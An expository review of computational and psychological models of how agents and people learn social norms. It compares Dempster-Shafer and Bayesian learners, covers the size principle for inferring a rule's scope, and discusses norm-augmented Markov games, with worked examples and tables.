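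The calculation is simple for complete answer sheets. The sheet gives the answer to the question, so both conditional terms are 1 if it is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". With p2 = 0.1, a first "yes" moves the interval from [0, 1] to [0.1, 1], and a "no" after that moves it to [0.09, 0.9]. With fixed weights, the interval's width after n answers is p1^n, whatever the answers were.

The width of the interval measures only how many people the program has heard from, although Sarathy and colleagues write that the remaining uncertainty reflects people's imperfect agreement. In the companion paper, an agent that knew where it was ended with [0.63, 1.0] for reading in the library, which everyone accepted, and [0.27, 0.64] for talking there, which 42% accepted. Both intervals are 0.37 wide. Neither paper gives the weights, but a fixed p2 of about 1/30 would produce this width after 30 answers, the number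 the first paper used for each context.

It is also not quite accurate to describe this as learning from observation, as the papers do. A survey participant says "no" to running in the library, but a visitor only sees that people aren't running, which may be because they came to read. The proposed method for using real observations counts anyone who does something as endorsing it, so it also fails to separate what people do from what they approve of. In the littered garage studied by Cialdini and colleagues, a learner using this method could conclude that people approve of littering.

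### From the library to the boardroom

In the companion paper, two simulated agents learn permissions for reading, talking, walking and listening in a library and a boardroom. The data also cover using computers, but only in the library, and drinking, but only in the boardroom. The agents start in the library and walk into the boardroom once. The first agent always knows where it is, whereas the second is unsure near the door and counts what it learns there towards both places.

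| Permission | Participants who accepted it | Agent that knows the context | Agent that is unsure near the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.0] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Using computers in the boardroom | no data | [0, 1] | [0.13, 0.99] |

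The first agent's intervals contain the true acceptance rate for all ten permissions with data. The second agent's intervals miss it for six of the ten, some narrowly. Yet for the four actions that occur in both places, the second agent's intervals are narrower, about 0.22 wide instead of 0.37, because it has counted some answers twice.

Sarathy and colleagues predicted that an agent unsure of its context would also be less certain about norms, and that the extra data would narrow its intervals. Only the second prediction came true. They present the result as a success because they aimed to represent how agents with different senses come to hold different beliefs. But for a robot that has to behave well, this is the worst combination, because the second agent wrongly believes talking is acceptable in the library and has become more confident of it.

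The test doesn't include going back to the library. Returning should make no difference to the first agent, because it has separate intervals for each place and they stay fixed while it is elsewhere. The second agent would mix what it has learned about the two places a little more each time it moved between them.

### The same problem with ordinary probabilities

A Bayesian learner can treat the share of people who approve of an action as an unknown number. With a uniform prior, every share from 0 to 1 is equally probable at the start. After k approvals from n people, the learner's estimate is

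(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Suppose 9 of 10 people approve of walking around in the library and 2 of 10 approve of it in the boardroom. The learner estimates the probability of approval as 10/12 = 0.83 in the library and 3/12 = 0.25 in the boardroom. If it pooled the answers, it would get 12/22 = 0.55 for both rooms, making it too hesitant to walk around in the library and far too willing to do so in the boardroom.

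This learner also has intervals, but their width depends on how much people agree. After 30 approvals out of 30, the share lies between 0.89 and 1.00 with 95% probability. After 13 out of 30, it lies between 0.27 and 0.61, an interval about three times as wide.

Separate counts have a drawback, which is that the learner starts from nothing in every new place. Someone who knows five libraries shouldn't need to see thirty people before deciding how to behave in a sixth. A hierarchical prior solves this by treating the approval rates in similar contexts as draws from a common distribution. The estimate for one context is then

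(k + s × m) / (n + s)

where m is the average approval rate in contexts of this kind and s says how many observations that average is worth. In an invented example, walking has an average approval rate of 0.85 in the libraries the learner knows, and s is 20. In a new library, one of the first two people disapproves. Counting this library alone would give 2/4 = 0.50, but the hierarchical estimate is (1 + 17)/(2 + 20) = 0.82. If this really is an unusual library, the evidence eventually wins. After 100 approvals from 200 people, the estimate is 0.53.

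The learner doesn't have to know m and s in advance, because it gives them priors as well and updates these from all the contexts together. If walking is about equally acceptable in every library it has seen, a large s becomes more probable, and its estimate for a new library depends heavily on the others. If acceptability varies widely between libraries, s stays small and the estimate for each library depends mostly on evidence from that library. Evidence from boardrooms can be included at a further level, where it affects the estimate for libraries only weakly. The 66% acceptance rate for imported actions seems a reasonable starting point for an action that the learner has seen only in quite different settings.

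### What counts as a context

The researchers chose the scenes in these studies, so their agents never had to discover that a library and a boardroom are different kinds of place. In a real building, a learner may also have to work out where one context ends and another begins. Sarathy and colleagues describe a library with a reception, stacks, conference rooms and a checkout desk. Their learner sees people talking at the desk and concludes that talking is permitted in the library. If the desk is a separate context, the learner has applied its norm too widely.

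A Bayesian learner can compare possible boundaries between settings in the same way as it compares norms. For the walking data above, one hypothesis is that both rooms have the same approval rate, and the other is that each room has its own. Averaged over all possible rates, the answers are about 65 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first. A learner that started with even odds would then be 98% sure that the rooms differ. If 9 of 10 people had approved in each room, the answers would have favoured a single rate by a factor of 3. One approval in the library and one disapproval in the boardroom would favour separate rates by a factor of only 1.5, so a learner can't be confident after one answer from each room.

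Comparing every possible set of context boundaries soon becomes impractical, since just ten places can be sorted into contexts in 115,975 ways. Norms can depend on group, role or recent events as well as place, so in practice someone has to choose which features the learner can use to distinguish contexts.

Even with the right boundaries, the learner has to recognise which context it is in, and other people's behaviour can help it do so. Suppose an agent at the boardroom door gives each room a probability of 0.5 and then meets someone who approves of walking around. Using the estimates of 0.83 for the library and 0.25 for the boardroom, the probability that the agent is still in the library rises to 0.77. The agent should then count the approval as roughly 0.77 of an observation for the library and 0.23 for the boardroom. These add up to one observation, so uncertainty about the context doesn't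 create extra evidence, whereas it did for the second agent.

A learner can go wrong if it uses the same behaviour both to identify the context and to learn its norms. If it is convinced that nobody walks around in boardrooms, it may take any room where people do so for a library, and then it will never find out that it was wrong about boardrooms. Bookshelves and signs are safer clues to the context because they don't depend on the norm in question.

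### When norms change

If a learner fails to notice a change of context, the norms themselves will seem to have changed. Norms do sometimes change. If a library decides to allow phone calls, for example, years of frowns at people who took them are a poor guide to whether calls are now acceptable.

The weights in the update rule let Sarathy and colleagues' program adapt. If p2 stays fixed, each new answer reduces the influence of all earlier ones. With p2 at 1/30, the estimate moves halfway to the new approval rate after about 20 answers. Raising p2 to 0.1 cuts this to about 7. A learner that weighted all answers equally and had already collected 300 would need 300 more to move halfway.

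The drawback is a less steady estimate. If half the community approves, a program with p2 at 1/30 will typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points however many answers it observes, and one with p2 at 0.1 by 11 or 12. The intervals don't reflect this error. After 200 answers with p2 at 1/30, the interval would be only about 0.001 wide, although the estimate would still vary by several percentage points. A Bayesian learner can forget in a similar way by shrinking its old counts by a thirtieth before adding each new answer. Its counts then never add up to more than 30 or so, and its intervals stay about as wide as they should be for 30 observations.

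### Ignorance and missing priors

Sarathy and colleagues prefer Dempster-Shafer theory to Bayesian probability mainly because it can represent ignorance and needs no prior, which helps when a prior would be hard to justify.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains the first reason with two coins, a modern euro that extensive tests have shown to be fair and a battered ancient coin that nobody has tossed. A single probability of 0.5 for heads describes both, but a belief function assigns heads [0.5, 0.5] for the euro and [0, 1] for the ancient coin. Similarly, a newcomer who has never seen anyone eat in a boardroom is in a different position from one who knows that half the company objects to it.

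Bayesians reply that well-supported beliefs are more stable, an answer the entry credits to Brian Skyrms and Hannes Leitgeb. One approval raises the estimated approval rate from 0.50 to 0.67 for a newcomer with no evidence, but only to 0.505 for someone who has already heard 50 approvals from 100 people. The two start with the same average estimate but different distributions over approval rates.

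As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this difference doesn't affect how a standard Bayesian bets on the next toss, though many sensible people would rather bet on the euro. A newcomer who has to decide at once whether to eat will also treat both cases the same way. But newcomers can usually wait and watch, and a Bayesian learner can calculate that watching is worth more when one observation would change its mind.

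The second reason is weaker because, although the program has no prior, somebody has to choose p1 and p2, which determine how quickly its initial ignorance shrinks. With p2 at 1/30, the middle of the interval is about 0.82 after thirty people all approve. That is no less arbitrary than a uniform prior, which would give 0.97, and it is harder to interpret.

The meaning of the intervals is also unclear. Sarathy and colleagues write that an interval contains the true probability, but Pearl (1990) argues in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence proves A, which can be much lower than the probability that A is true. In his *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, he reports that most commentators agreed that the intervals do not represent a range of possible probabilities. In this program, the lower end is the estimate if all the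 weight not yet used up by the answers went to "no", and the upper end is the estimate if all of it went to "yes". The true rate can fall outside the interval, as the second agent's results show.

Pearl's most relevant objection is that belief functions handle conditional rules badly, and context-dependent norms are conditional rules. He considers the rules "if A then B", with certainty 0.9, and "if not A then B", with certainty 0.7. Suppose A means being in the library and B means being allowed to drink water. Someone who doesn't know whether they are in the library should believe that drinking is allowed with a certainty between 0.7 and 0.9. The usual way of writing such rules as belief functions gives 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because B is provable only if both rules hold. Sarathy and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a separate set of intervals for each context, but they don't explain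 how an agent should combine them when it has to act without knowing which context it is in.

### Learning from what people say

Newcomers also learn norms by being told. Olson and Forbus built a program that reads simple sentences and extracts a behaviour, a context, and either a rule or a frequency (*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, 2021). It learns an injunctive norm from "you should not eat on the bus" and a descriptive one from "people never eat on the bus". It stores the two separately, so it can learn that stealing is forbidden and also that people sometimes steal.

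In a test, the program recognised all 100 sentences that expressed norms and wrongly found norms in only 4 of 135 others. After training, it correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had read. The researchers had written or simplified the sentences, and the questions followed two fixed patterns, so the test shows that the method works on clear statements but does not show that it can follow ordinary conversation.

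Olson and Forbus chose belief functions partly because some evidence is ambiguous. They imagine a child in a steakhouse who sees another child throw peanut shells on the floor without anyone objecting. Throwing shells there might be obligatory or optional, and a belief function can assign mass to "obligatory or optional" without dividing it between the two. A Bayesian learner can also represent this ambiguity. The lack of objection is about equally likely in both cases, so it barely changes their relative odds and lowers only the probability that throwing shells is forbidden.

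The program combines statements using Dempster's rule, which multiplies the masses of two pieces of evidence, discards the combinations that contradict each other and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. In one example, the program receives five statements about eating on the bus and gives each a mass of 0.9. Two mean that eating is optional, two that it is forbidden and one that it is obligatory. "Optional" and "forbidden" each end up with a belief of about 0.48. If one more person said "you can eat on the bus", the belief in "optional" would rise to 0.90, although only half of the six speakers would have said so.

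This is a general feature of the rule. Wang (2013), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proves that repeatedly applying it to mixed evidence drives belief to 0 or 1 unless the two sides balance exactly. If statements for and against a norm carry equal weight, a learner will eventually reach the same belief whether 51% or 99% of the community supports the norm. That is reasonable if the norm either exists or doesn't and the speakers are independent witnesses who are sometimes wrong. If people in the community disagree about whether to support the norm, the result describes them poorly, and the averaging rule of Sarathy and colleagues is better suited.

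In 2024 the two Northwestern University researchers behind the program developed the approach into a formal theory of how to learn a community's beliefs from statements such as "you should help others". In their example, a visitor to an island hears from a friend, Mary, that people don't have to wear shoes in public. Later a barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor considers Mary 90% reliable and the barista, who is under pressure, only 30%. The conflict between the two statements has a mass of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.7 / 0.73 = 0.86 that shoes are not required. Mary's remark doesn't establish whether shoes are optional or forbidden, so the theory leaves that undecided.

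Under the theory, when testimony is combined, agreement should strengthen a belief, the order and grouping of statements shouldn't matter, repeating testimony should add nothing, and no speaker's testimony should completely override another's. Dempster's rule fails the last two requirements, so the researchers modified it to keep track of which statements it has already used and to always leave a little doubt about a speaker who seems completely reliable.

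The learner accepts a norm when the midpoint of the norm's interval reaches 0.9. The researchers prove that, with any threshold above 0.5, it can never accept two incompatible verdicts, such as that shoes are obligatory and that they are forbidden. If it accepts that something is obligatory, it also accepts that it is permitted. The time it needs grows linearly with the amount of testimony. These guarantees are useful, but the consistency guarantees are no reason to abandon Bayesian learning, since two incompatible verdicts can't both have a probability above 0.5 either.

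The theory has not been tested in experiments, and it depends heavily on the reliability figures. The researchers reject Bayesian priors because people cannot observe others' beliefs the way they can observe rolls of dice. They suggest that the visitor instead estimate Mary's reliability from how often the visitor would tell the truth in the same situation. They acknowledge that a machine has no such experience to draw on. A figure of 0.9 for Mary is as much a guess as a prior would be.

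A learner that ignores the order of statements also can't follow a changing norm unless it gives old testimony less weight. If the islanders started wearing shoes next year, the visitor would have to hear enough new statements to outweigh all the old ones. The researchers are considering a version that counts only each speaker's latest statement. This would prevent one talkative islander from outweighing the others and let the learner account for people changing their minds.

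## Inferring which group a rule covers

Norms can depend on who people are as well as where they are. Suppose a new employee sees a manager reprimand four people for leaving before five o'clock, and all four are trainees. The rule might apply to the whole office or only to trainees. A norm's scope is the set of people it applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, call a norm parochial if it covers some groups but not others, and inclusive if it covers everyone. Their examples of parochial norms include the rule that only cashiers may take money from the register, and the Mbuti's view that it was wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from villagers.

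People seldom say explicitly who a rule covers. Parents mostly tell young children "no" or "don't" without adding who else has to obey. A learner therefore has to infer who is covered from a few examples of people breaking the rule, usually without hearing about anyone who is exempt.

### Tribal bias or ordinary inference

Many psychologists attribute parochial norms to a deep-rooted and perhaps inborn tendency to think in groups. Partington and colleagues credit Chudek and Henrich with an evolutionary version of this view, in which people evolved to notice and adopt the common behaviour of their own community because coordination within communities mattered so much. Experiments with children seem to fit this view. Roberts and colleagues told children aged 3 to 12 about imaginary creatures called Hibbles, who eat red berries, and Glerks, who eat purple ones. Most children said it was not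 okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. If this tendency is automatic, learning that two groups have different habits is enough to make a child believe in a separate rule for each.

Partington and colleagues argue that a learner with no such bias could learn the same narrow rules, because the evidence often favours them. If the manager reprimands only trainees when many others also leave early, a rule for trainees is the better explanation. They formalise this idea with a principle from research on how children learn words.

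### The size principle

When 3- and 4-year-olds hear a new word for one Dalmatian, they apply it to dogs in general, but if they hear it for three Dalmatians, they apply it only to Dalmatians. Lopez (2018), in *Learning Moral Rules*, uses this finding from Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) to explain the reasoning. Three Dalmatians are consistent with either meaning, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all three examples to be the same breed.

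The size principle turns this into a likelihood. If someone draws n examples at random from the cases a rule covers, then

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of cases the rule covers)^n

provided that the rule covers all the examples. Otherwise the probability is zero. A rule that covers fewer cases gives each of them a higher probability, and the advantage multiplies with every example. Dice work the same way. The rolls 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4, 1 could come from a four-sided die or a ten-sided one, but they are (10/4)^8, or about 1,500, times as probable with the four-sided die.

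Now suppose that 20 people on an island are wearing ribbons, 10 of them Glerks and 10 Hibbles. A guide points out four ribbon-wearers who are breaking a rule, and all four are Glerks. If the rule is "no ribbons", each example is one of 20 possible cases. If it is "no ribbons for Glerks", each is one of 10. The likelihood ratio is

(1/10)^4 / (1/20)^4 = 2^4 = 16

so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 16 to 1. A learner who thought the two rules equally probable beforehand would now give the narrow one a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. The formula allows the guide to pick the same person twice. With four different people, the ratio is about 23.

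On its own, the principle favours rules that are too narrow. A rule that forbids ribbons only to these four Glerks covers fewer cases than the general rule for Glerks, and the examples are (10/4)^4, or about 39, times as probable under it. As Xu and Tenenbaum pointed out about word learning, a learner who considered every logically possible hypothesis equally probable would never generalise. The prior has to rule out such narrow hypotheses or make them very improbable.

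### How the examples were chosen

The ratio of 16 depends on the guide choosing examples from everyone the rule covers. Perfors (2014) calls this strong sampling, and contrasts it with weak sampling, in which the learner picks the cases and a teacher labels them. If the newcomer picks four Glerks with ribbons and asks about each, the answer is "that's against the rule" whether or not the rule also covers Hibbles, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the newcomer learns nothing about the rule's scope. Asking about a single Hibble would be better, because the answer would show whether the rule covers Hibbles too.

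Real sanctions often fall between these cases. A warden who patrols only the Glerk side of the island, or who dislikes Glerks, will catch only Glerks even if the rule covers everyone. A newcomer who ignores this possibility will wrongly infer that the rule covers only Glerks. Suppose instead that the newcomer thinks there is a 20% chance that the warden watches only Glerks, whatever the rule. The probability that all four offenders are Glerks under the inclusive rule is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.25, compared with 1 under the narrow rule. The likelihood ratio favouring the narrow rule is therefore 4 instead of 16. More arrests of Glerks would add little, because the ratio can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5.

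People pay some attention to how examples were chosen. Lewis and Frank repeated a word-learning experiment in which learners had generalised more narrowly from a knowledgeable teacher's examples than from those of someone who didn't know the word. Across five experiments they found the same effect, but smaller than in the original.

### Ribbons and hats on an island

Partington and colleagues recruited 480 adults through Mechanical Turk to test whether people use the size principle for norms. Participants saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, with the words "This is against the rule." That group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the population, depending on the condition.

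Participants next judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule. These were members of each group, with and without a ribbon, and a purple, spiky visitor called a Zorg, who wore one. Participants also put the rule into words, then repeated the procedure with hats instead of ribbons.

The design separates the two explanations because ribbons are equally common in both groups. A bias toward treating a group's habits as rules would have the same effect in every condition. The size principle predicts that more people will infer a narrow rule when the four offenders come from a small group. The table compares the participants' judgements with the model's predictions for a learner who initially considers the two rules equally probable.

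| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Evidence for the narrow rule | Predicted probability that the rule covers the other group | Judgements applying it to the other group | Judgements applying it to the visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

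Judgements changed in the predicted direction, and so did the rules participants wrote down. Among those who stated a rule, 30% in the 20% condition gave an inclusive one, compared with 78% in the 100% condition. In every condition, 83% to 92% of judgements applied the rule to another ribbon-wearer from the offenders' group, so participants had understood the examples. These results are good evidence that adults use group sizes to infer scope, and that a bias based on group habits can't be the whole explanation.

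### How well the model fits

The model predicts the direction of the effect much better than its size. Participants applied the rule to the other group far more often than it predicted, especially when the offenders came from a small minority. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules, which is the opposite of a tribal bias.

A prior in favour of inclusive rules is not enough to explain the figures, however, because no single prior gives all four results. To produce the observed shares, the prior would have to favour the inclusive rule by about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition, and just over 2 to 1 in the other two. Participants apparently found the four examples less informative than the size principle implies.

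Participants' doubt about the sampling could be the reason. The published procedure does not include telling them how the researchers chose the four offenders. A learner might start with odds of 7 to 3 for the inclusive rule and allow a 17% chance that the examples would have come from one group regardless of the rule. That learner would give the inclusive rule probabilities of 0.29, 0.34, 0.54 and 0.70 in the four conditions. These are close to the observed shares, but two adjustable numbers can easily fit four averages, so the fit shows only that the explanation is possible. Researchers could test it by telling participants how the offenders were chosen.

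The comparison also assumes that if the inclusive rule has a probability of 6%, then 6% of people will answer "inclusive". If every participant had instead given the more probable answer, an unbiased group would have chosen the narrow rule unanimously in the first three conditions. Differences between people's priors could also flatten the averages.

### What people assumed about the visitor

Prior knowledge of social categories matters most for the visitor, because the examples don't settle whether a rule for "everyone" includes outsiders. In *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (2020), an earlier paper on the same 480 adults, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir calculated the chance of applying the rule to the visitor as a weighted average:

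P(visitor covered) = P(inclusive) × P(visitor covered | inclusive) + P(narrow) × P(visitor covered | narrow)

They took the first factor in each product from participants' own answers about scope and set the last to 0.05. The results best matched the data when the probability that an inclusive rule covered the visitor was 0.99. They conclude that participants put the visitor in the same category as the islanders who were subject to the rule. But the experiment didn't vary what participants knew about the visitor, so the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for an effect of group size.

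Even at 0.99, the formula gives only about 0.32 for the 20% condition, where participants applied the rule to the visitor 42% of the time. In at least 14% of judgements in that condition, they must have exempted the other islanders but not the visitor. This makes sense if they also learned from the absence of reprimands, since they had seen 28 members of the majority wear ribbons without being reprimanded but had not seen any Zorgs do so.

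### Children assume that rules are for everyone

Partington and colleagues ran the 20% and 80% conditions with 120 children aged 5 to 8 over video calls. The 7- and 8-year-olds responded much as adults had. They applied the rule to all three ribbon-wearers (one from each group and the visitor) in 12 of 51 usable trials when the offenders came from the minority, and in 25 of 45 when they came from the majority. The 5- and 6-year-olds did so about 60% of the time in both conditions.

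The younger children's statements of the rule are harder to interpret. Partington and colleagues report that these did reflect group size, but their percentages combine all ages. Of the stated rules, 45% were narrow in the minority condition and 31% in the majority condition. Ten of the 198 statements were of the extreme kind that the size principle alone would favour, such as "Only certain Glerks cannot wear hats". The researchers also excluded 22% of the children's trials because the child didn't apply the rule even to another member of the offenders' group.

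The younger children's answers are surprising because children of three and a half already use this kind of evidence to infer preferences. If someone takes only blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles, preschoolers conclude that the person likes blue flowers. Partington and colleagues suggest that children see preferences as personal but expect norms to hold for others too. The children may also have seen too little reason for separate rules, since the two groups on the island differed only in name and appearance.

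The two studies' results may differ because the children who wouldn't let Glerks eat red berries heard general statements about what each group eats, whereas the children in the ribbon study saw individuals breaking a rule. Researchers also disagree about what counts as bias. In *Is children's norm learning rational?* (2021), a meta-analysis covering 1,369 children, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir argue that earlier studies were wrong to compare children's answers with random guessing. If all the evidence comes from one group, an unbiased learner should favour a narrow rule more than half the time, so choosing it more often than chance is not a sign of tribalism.

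Inborn mechanisms could still contribute. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* found that by middle childhood, children quickly infer how generous people are in a new setting and adjust their own behaviour only in that setting. The researchers consider this consistent with evolved mechanisms for learning norms. A Bayesian learner could behave the same way, and evolution could have produced such a learner.

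### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

The size principle may also explain what kind of conduct people think a rule forbids. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, applied it to norms before the work on parochial scope. They asked why people learn narrow rules when utilitarian ones, which judge conduct by its results, would also fit the evidence. An act-based rule forbids causing a certain outcome, while a consequence-based rule also forbids letting it happen. For example, "Don't spill paint" is act-based, while the consequence-based rule "Make sure no paint gets spilled" would also condemn someone who watched a tin tip over and did nothing.

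Causing a spill breaks both the act-based rule and the consequence-based rule, but merely allowing one breaks only the consequence-based rule. The act-based rule is therefore narrower, just as a rule for Glerks is narrower than a rule for everyone. Children mostly see adults object to things that people do. Lopez suggests that a child may get a harsher scolding for taking a playmate's cookie than for failing to share. If the rule were consequence-based, it would be a coincidence that so many of the examples were acts.

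Participants in the experiments learned invented rules from sample violations. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who saw only examples of someone causing an outcome did not think that failing to prevent the outcome broke the rule. They extended the rule to such failures only if the examples included some.

The argument is a reply to moral nativists, who hold that children hear too little about such distinctions to learn them and must be born with a moral grammar. But one experimental result seems to support the nativists. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, note that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. Under the size principle, it takes several examples to provide strong evidence. If there are as many ways to allow a spill as to cause one, a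 single act favours the act-based rule by only 2 to 1. The participants' confidence after one example suggests that they expected an act-based rule from the start, perhaps because they were born with that expectation.

Ayars and Nichols reply that people could have learned the expectation from other rules. Most rules people know are act-based. From these rules, people form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are usually like, which gives them a prior for the next rule. If nine out of ten familiar rules are act-based, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and a single example raises them to 18 to 1, or a probability of 0.95.

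They tested this by giving participants other rules first:

- People who had just learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to interpret a new rule in that way than people who had learned three act-based ones.
- Three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than one.
- People who had read about laws that punish even accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

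These results show that experience can change the expectation, even within one session, but not that experience created it, because an inborn bias could be just as easy to adjust. To find out where the expectation came from, researchers would need evidence from young children or from communities whose rules are mostly about outcomes. The theory also assumes that the learner already understands acting, intending and allowing, and doesn't explain how children acquire these concepts.

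A different objection is that learning a rule correctly doesn't make it a good one. *Learning social rules* accepts that the participants' caution makes sense for arbitrary rules and laws, but argues that people should ask what purpose a moral rule serves and extend it wherever the purpose applies. It is hard to think of a purpose for the right to vote that would include men but not women, but a learner using the size principle would infer the narrow rule from a society where only men vote. In *Rational rules*, a 2021 book that develops the theory, Nichols replies that people may come to accept more inclusive rules if they get different evidence. In *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, May (2023) doubts that this is how attitudes usually change. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a relative or friend they already loved came out, and he thinks they were resolving a conflict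 in their own views, not correcting a mistake about the rule.

### Learning a group's values from its members

A rule about ribbons either covers Hibbles or doesn't, but concern for other people is a matter of degree. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how someone might learn what weight a community gives to the interests of relatives, fellow members and strangers. Each person has weights on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards someone who cooperates with them personally) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative circle). The weights add up to 1. How much person i cares about person j is

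care(i, j) = Σ weight of i on the principle × (1 if that relationship holds between i and j, otherwise 0)

plus a term for personal feelings that the principles don't cover. Suppose someone puts 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.2 on in-group and 0.1 on all people. A sister in the same group then gets 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, and a stranger from another group gets 0.1. Someone with a high in-group weight and a low weight on all people has parochial values.

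The learner sees only choices, such as whether someone gives up a little of their own welfare to help another person. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what their weights favour. It also assumes that each person's weights vary around an average for their group, which it doesn't know in advance:

weights of i ~ Normal(average of i's group, spread within the group)

Each choice therefore changes the learner's estimates of the person who made it, the group's average and, through that average, every other member. The same kind of pooling lets a learner apply experience of several libraries to a new one. A newcomer who has watched a few members of a family business favour their relatives will expect the next member to do so too.

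Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 20 people in two groups and gave the learner 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of their choices, most of them made by its own relatives and group. The learner quickly learned its own group's values but remained quite uncertain about the other's. Observing one group didn't help it much in inferring the other's values, because the model gives each group a separate average. The researchers mention that a learner could instead assume a single average for everyone, which would let it generalise further but hide real differences between groups.

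The simulation shows that such learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't show whether people do it. Some evidence suggests that people generalise from members to groups. In *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, participants who saw only one member follow a possible norm, and nobody break it, thought it more likely than not that the group had the norm. When some members broke it, participants' belief in the norm rose with the share who followed it.

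Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also distinguish learning what a group values from adopting its values. Their learner moves its own weights towards those of people it cares about, which tends to average out differences over generations. It also adjusts its weights when they conflict with its feelings about a particular person. Someone who puts little weight on outsiders but grows fond of one can remove the conflict by giving more weight to that person's whole group. May describes a similar change in the relatives of gay people.

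## Learning a system of norms by watching a community

A newcomer usually meets many rules at once, among people who may never scold anyone. Oldenburg and Tan built a learner for this situation. It infers a normative system, or set of norms, by watching members of a community pursue their own goals. Like Tan and Ong's two-person network, the model assumes that people share norms but have their own desires. Its agents also plan many steps ahead, and some of their duties take time to carry out.

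### A game with norms added

The model starts from a Markov game, a standard mathematical description of several agents acting in the same world. At each step, every agent chooses an action. The current state of the world and the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each agent receives its own reward, and later rewards count for less.

Oldenburg and Tan simulated an orchard beside a river, using parts of Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent test environments. Eating an apple earns 1 point, and every action subtracts 0.01. Apples grow back faster when there are more apples around them, so agents who pick all the apples in a patch may ruin it. The river gradually fills with dirt, which slows regrowth until an agent cleans it. Cleaning earns no points. Each agent has a marked territory that others can enter, and one of three appearances that mark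 it as a cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian".

Three additions turn this into what the paper calls a norm-augmented Markov game:

- Each agent has a prior over sets of norms. The prior treats norms as independent, so the probability of a set is the product of the probabilities of its members.
- Each agent pays a private cost for breaking norms it believes in.
- Each agent assumes that all the others share the same norms and know them for certain.

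The private cost changes the reward as follows, with the sum running over the norms that the action breaks:

reward with norms = ordinary reward − Σ P(norm) × cost of breaking it

An agent that is 60% sure of a norm with a penalty of 1 point loses 0.6 points by breaking it. The agent imposes this loss on itself, like a bad conscience. In the experiments, the penalty for breaking a prohibition is 1 point, so an agent that is certain of the norm gains no more from a forbidden apple than from an empty patch of ground.

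The assumption that everyone else knows the norms is false whenever there are other newcomers. But it spares the learner from working out what each of the others believes about the norms, which would be much harder.

Together, the additions can make a normative system sustain itself. If everyone believes in the same norms and cares enough about not breaking them, everyone complies, which confirms the belief. Oldenburg and Tan call this a normative equilibrium, and their definition doesn't require the norms to be useful.

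### Duties with conditions and deadlines

An obligation in this model has a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that fulfils it, and a deadline. The precondition of the cleaner's duty combines a role with a dirt level above 30%, and the deadline is 20 steps.

Suppose the dirt passes 30% at step 100. A cleaner who cleans the river at step 112 has complied with the norm, and one who has not cleaned the river by step 120 has broken it. A farmer who ignores the dirt has not broken it. The learner therefore has to see a cleaner near a dirty river to learn anything about this duty.

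A prohibition is simpler because it has no deadline. It specifies an action and a result the action must not have, such as moving onto a spot that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory.

Deadlines make planning harder, so agents switch between two ways of planning. Most of the time they plan for the most reward while taking prohibitions into account, and ignore duties that might arise later. When a duty's precondition comes true, they plan how to fulfil it, still weighing any prohibitions they would break. If several duties arise, they deal with them in order.

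### From planned values to beliefs

To learn from an action, the learner calculates how good that action would have been for somebody who obeyed a given norm. Planning supplies this figure, called a Q-value:

Q(action) = expected reward now + 0.9 × expected value of the best continuation

The learner turns these values into probabilities of choice with the Boltzmann rule, as Radkani and colleagues do for authorities choosing a punishment:

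P(action | norm) = e^Q(action) / sum of e^Q over all available actions

The Q-values in this formula come from a planner that has the candidate as its only norm. The learner uses the result as the likelihood in Bayes' rule to update every candidate, one at a time.

In an invented example, an agent walks past an apple in someone else's territory. Taking it is worth 2 without a norm against doing so and −1 with one, and leaving it is worth 0 either way. The agent leaves it with probability 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.73 if the norm exists and 1/(1 + e^2) = 0.12 if it doesn't.

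| What the other agent does | Probability with the norm | Probability without it | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apple | 0.73 | 0.12 | × 6.1 |
| Takes the apple | 0.27 | 0.88 | ÷ 3.3 |

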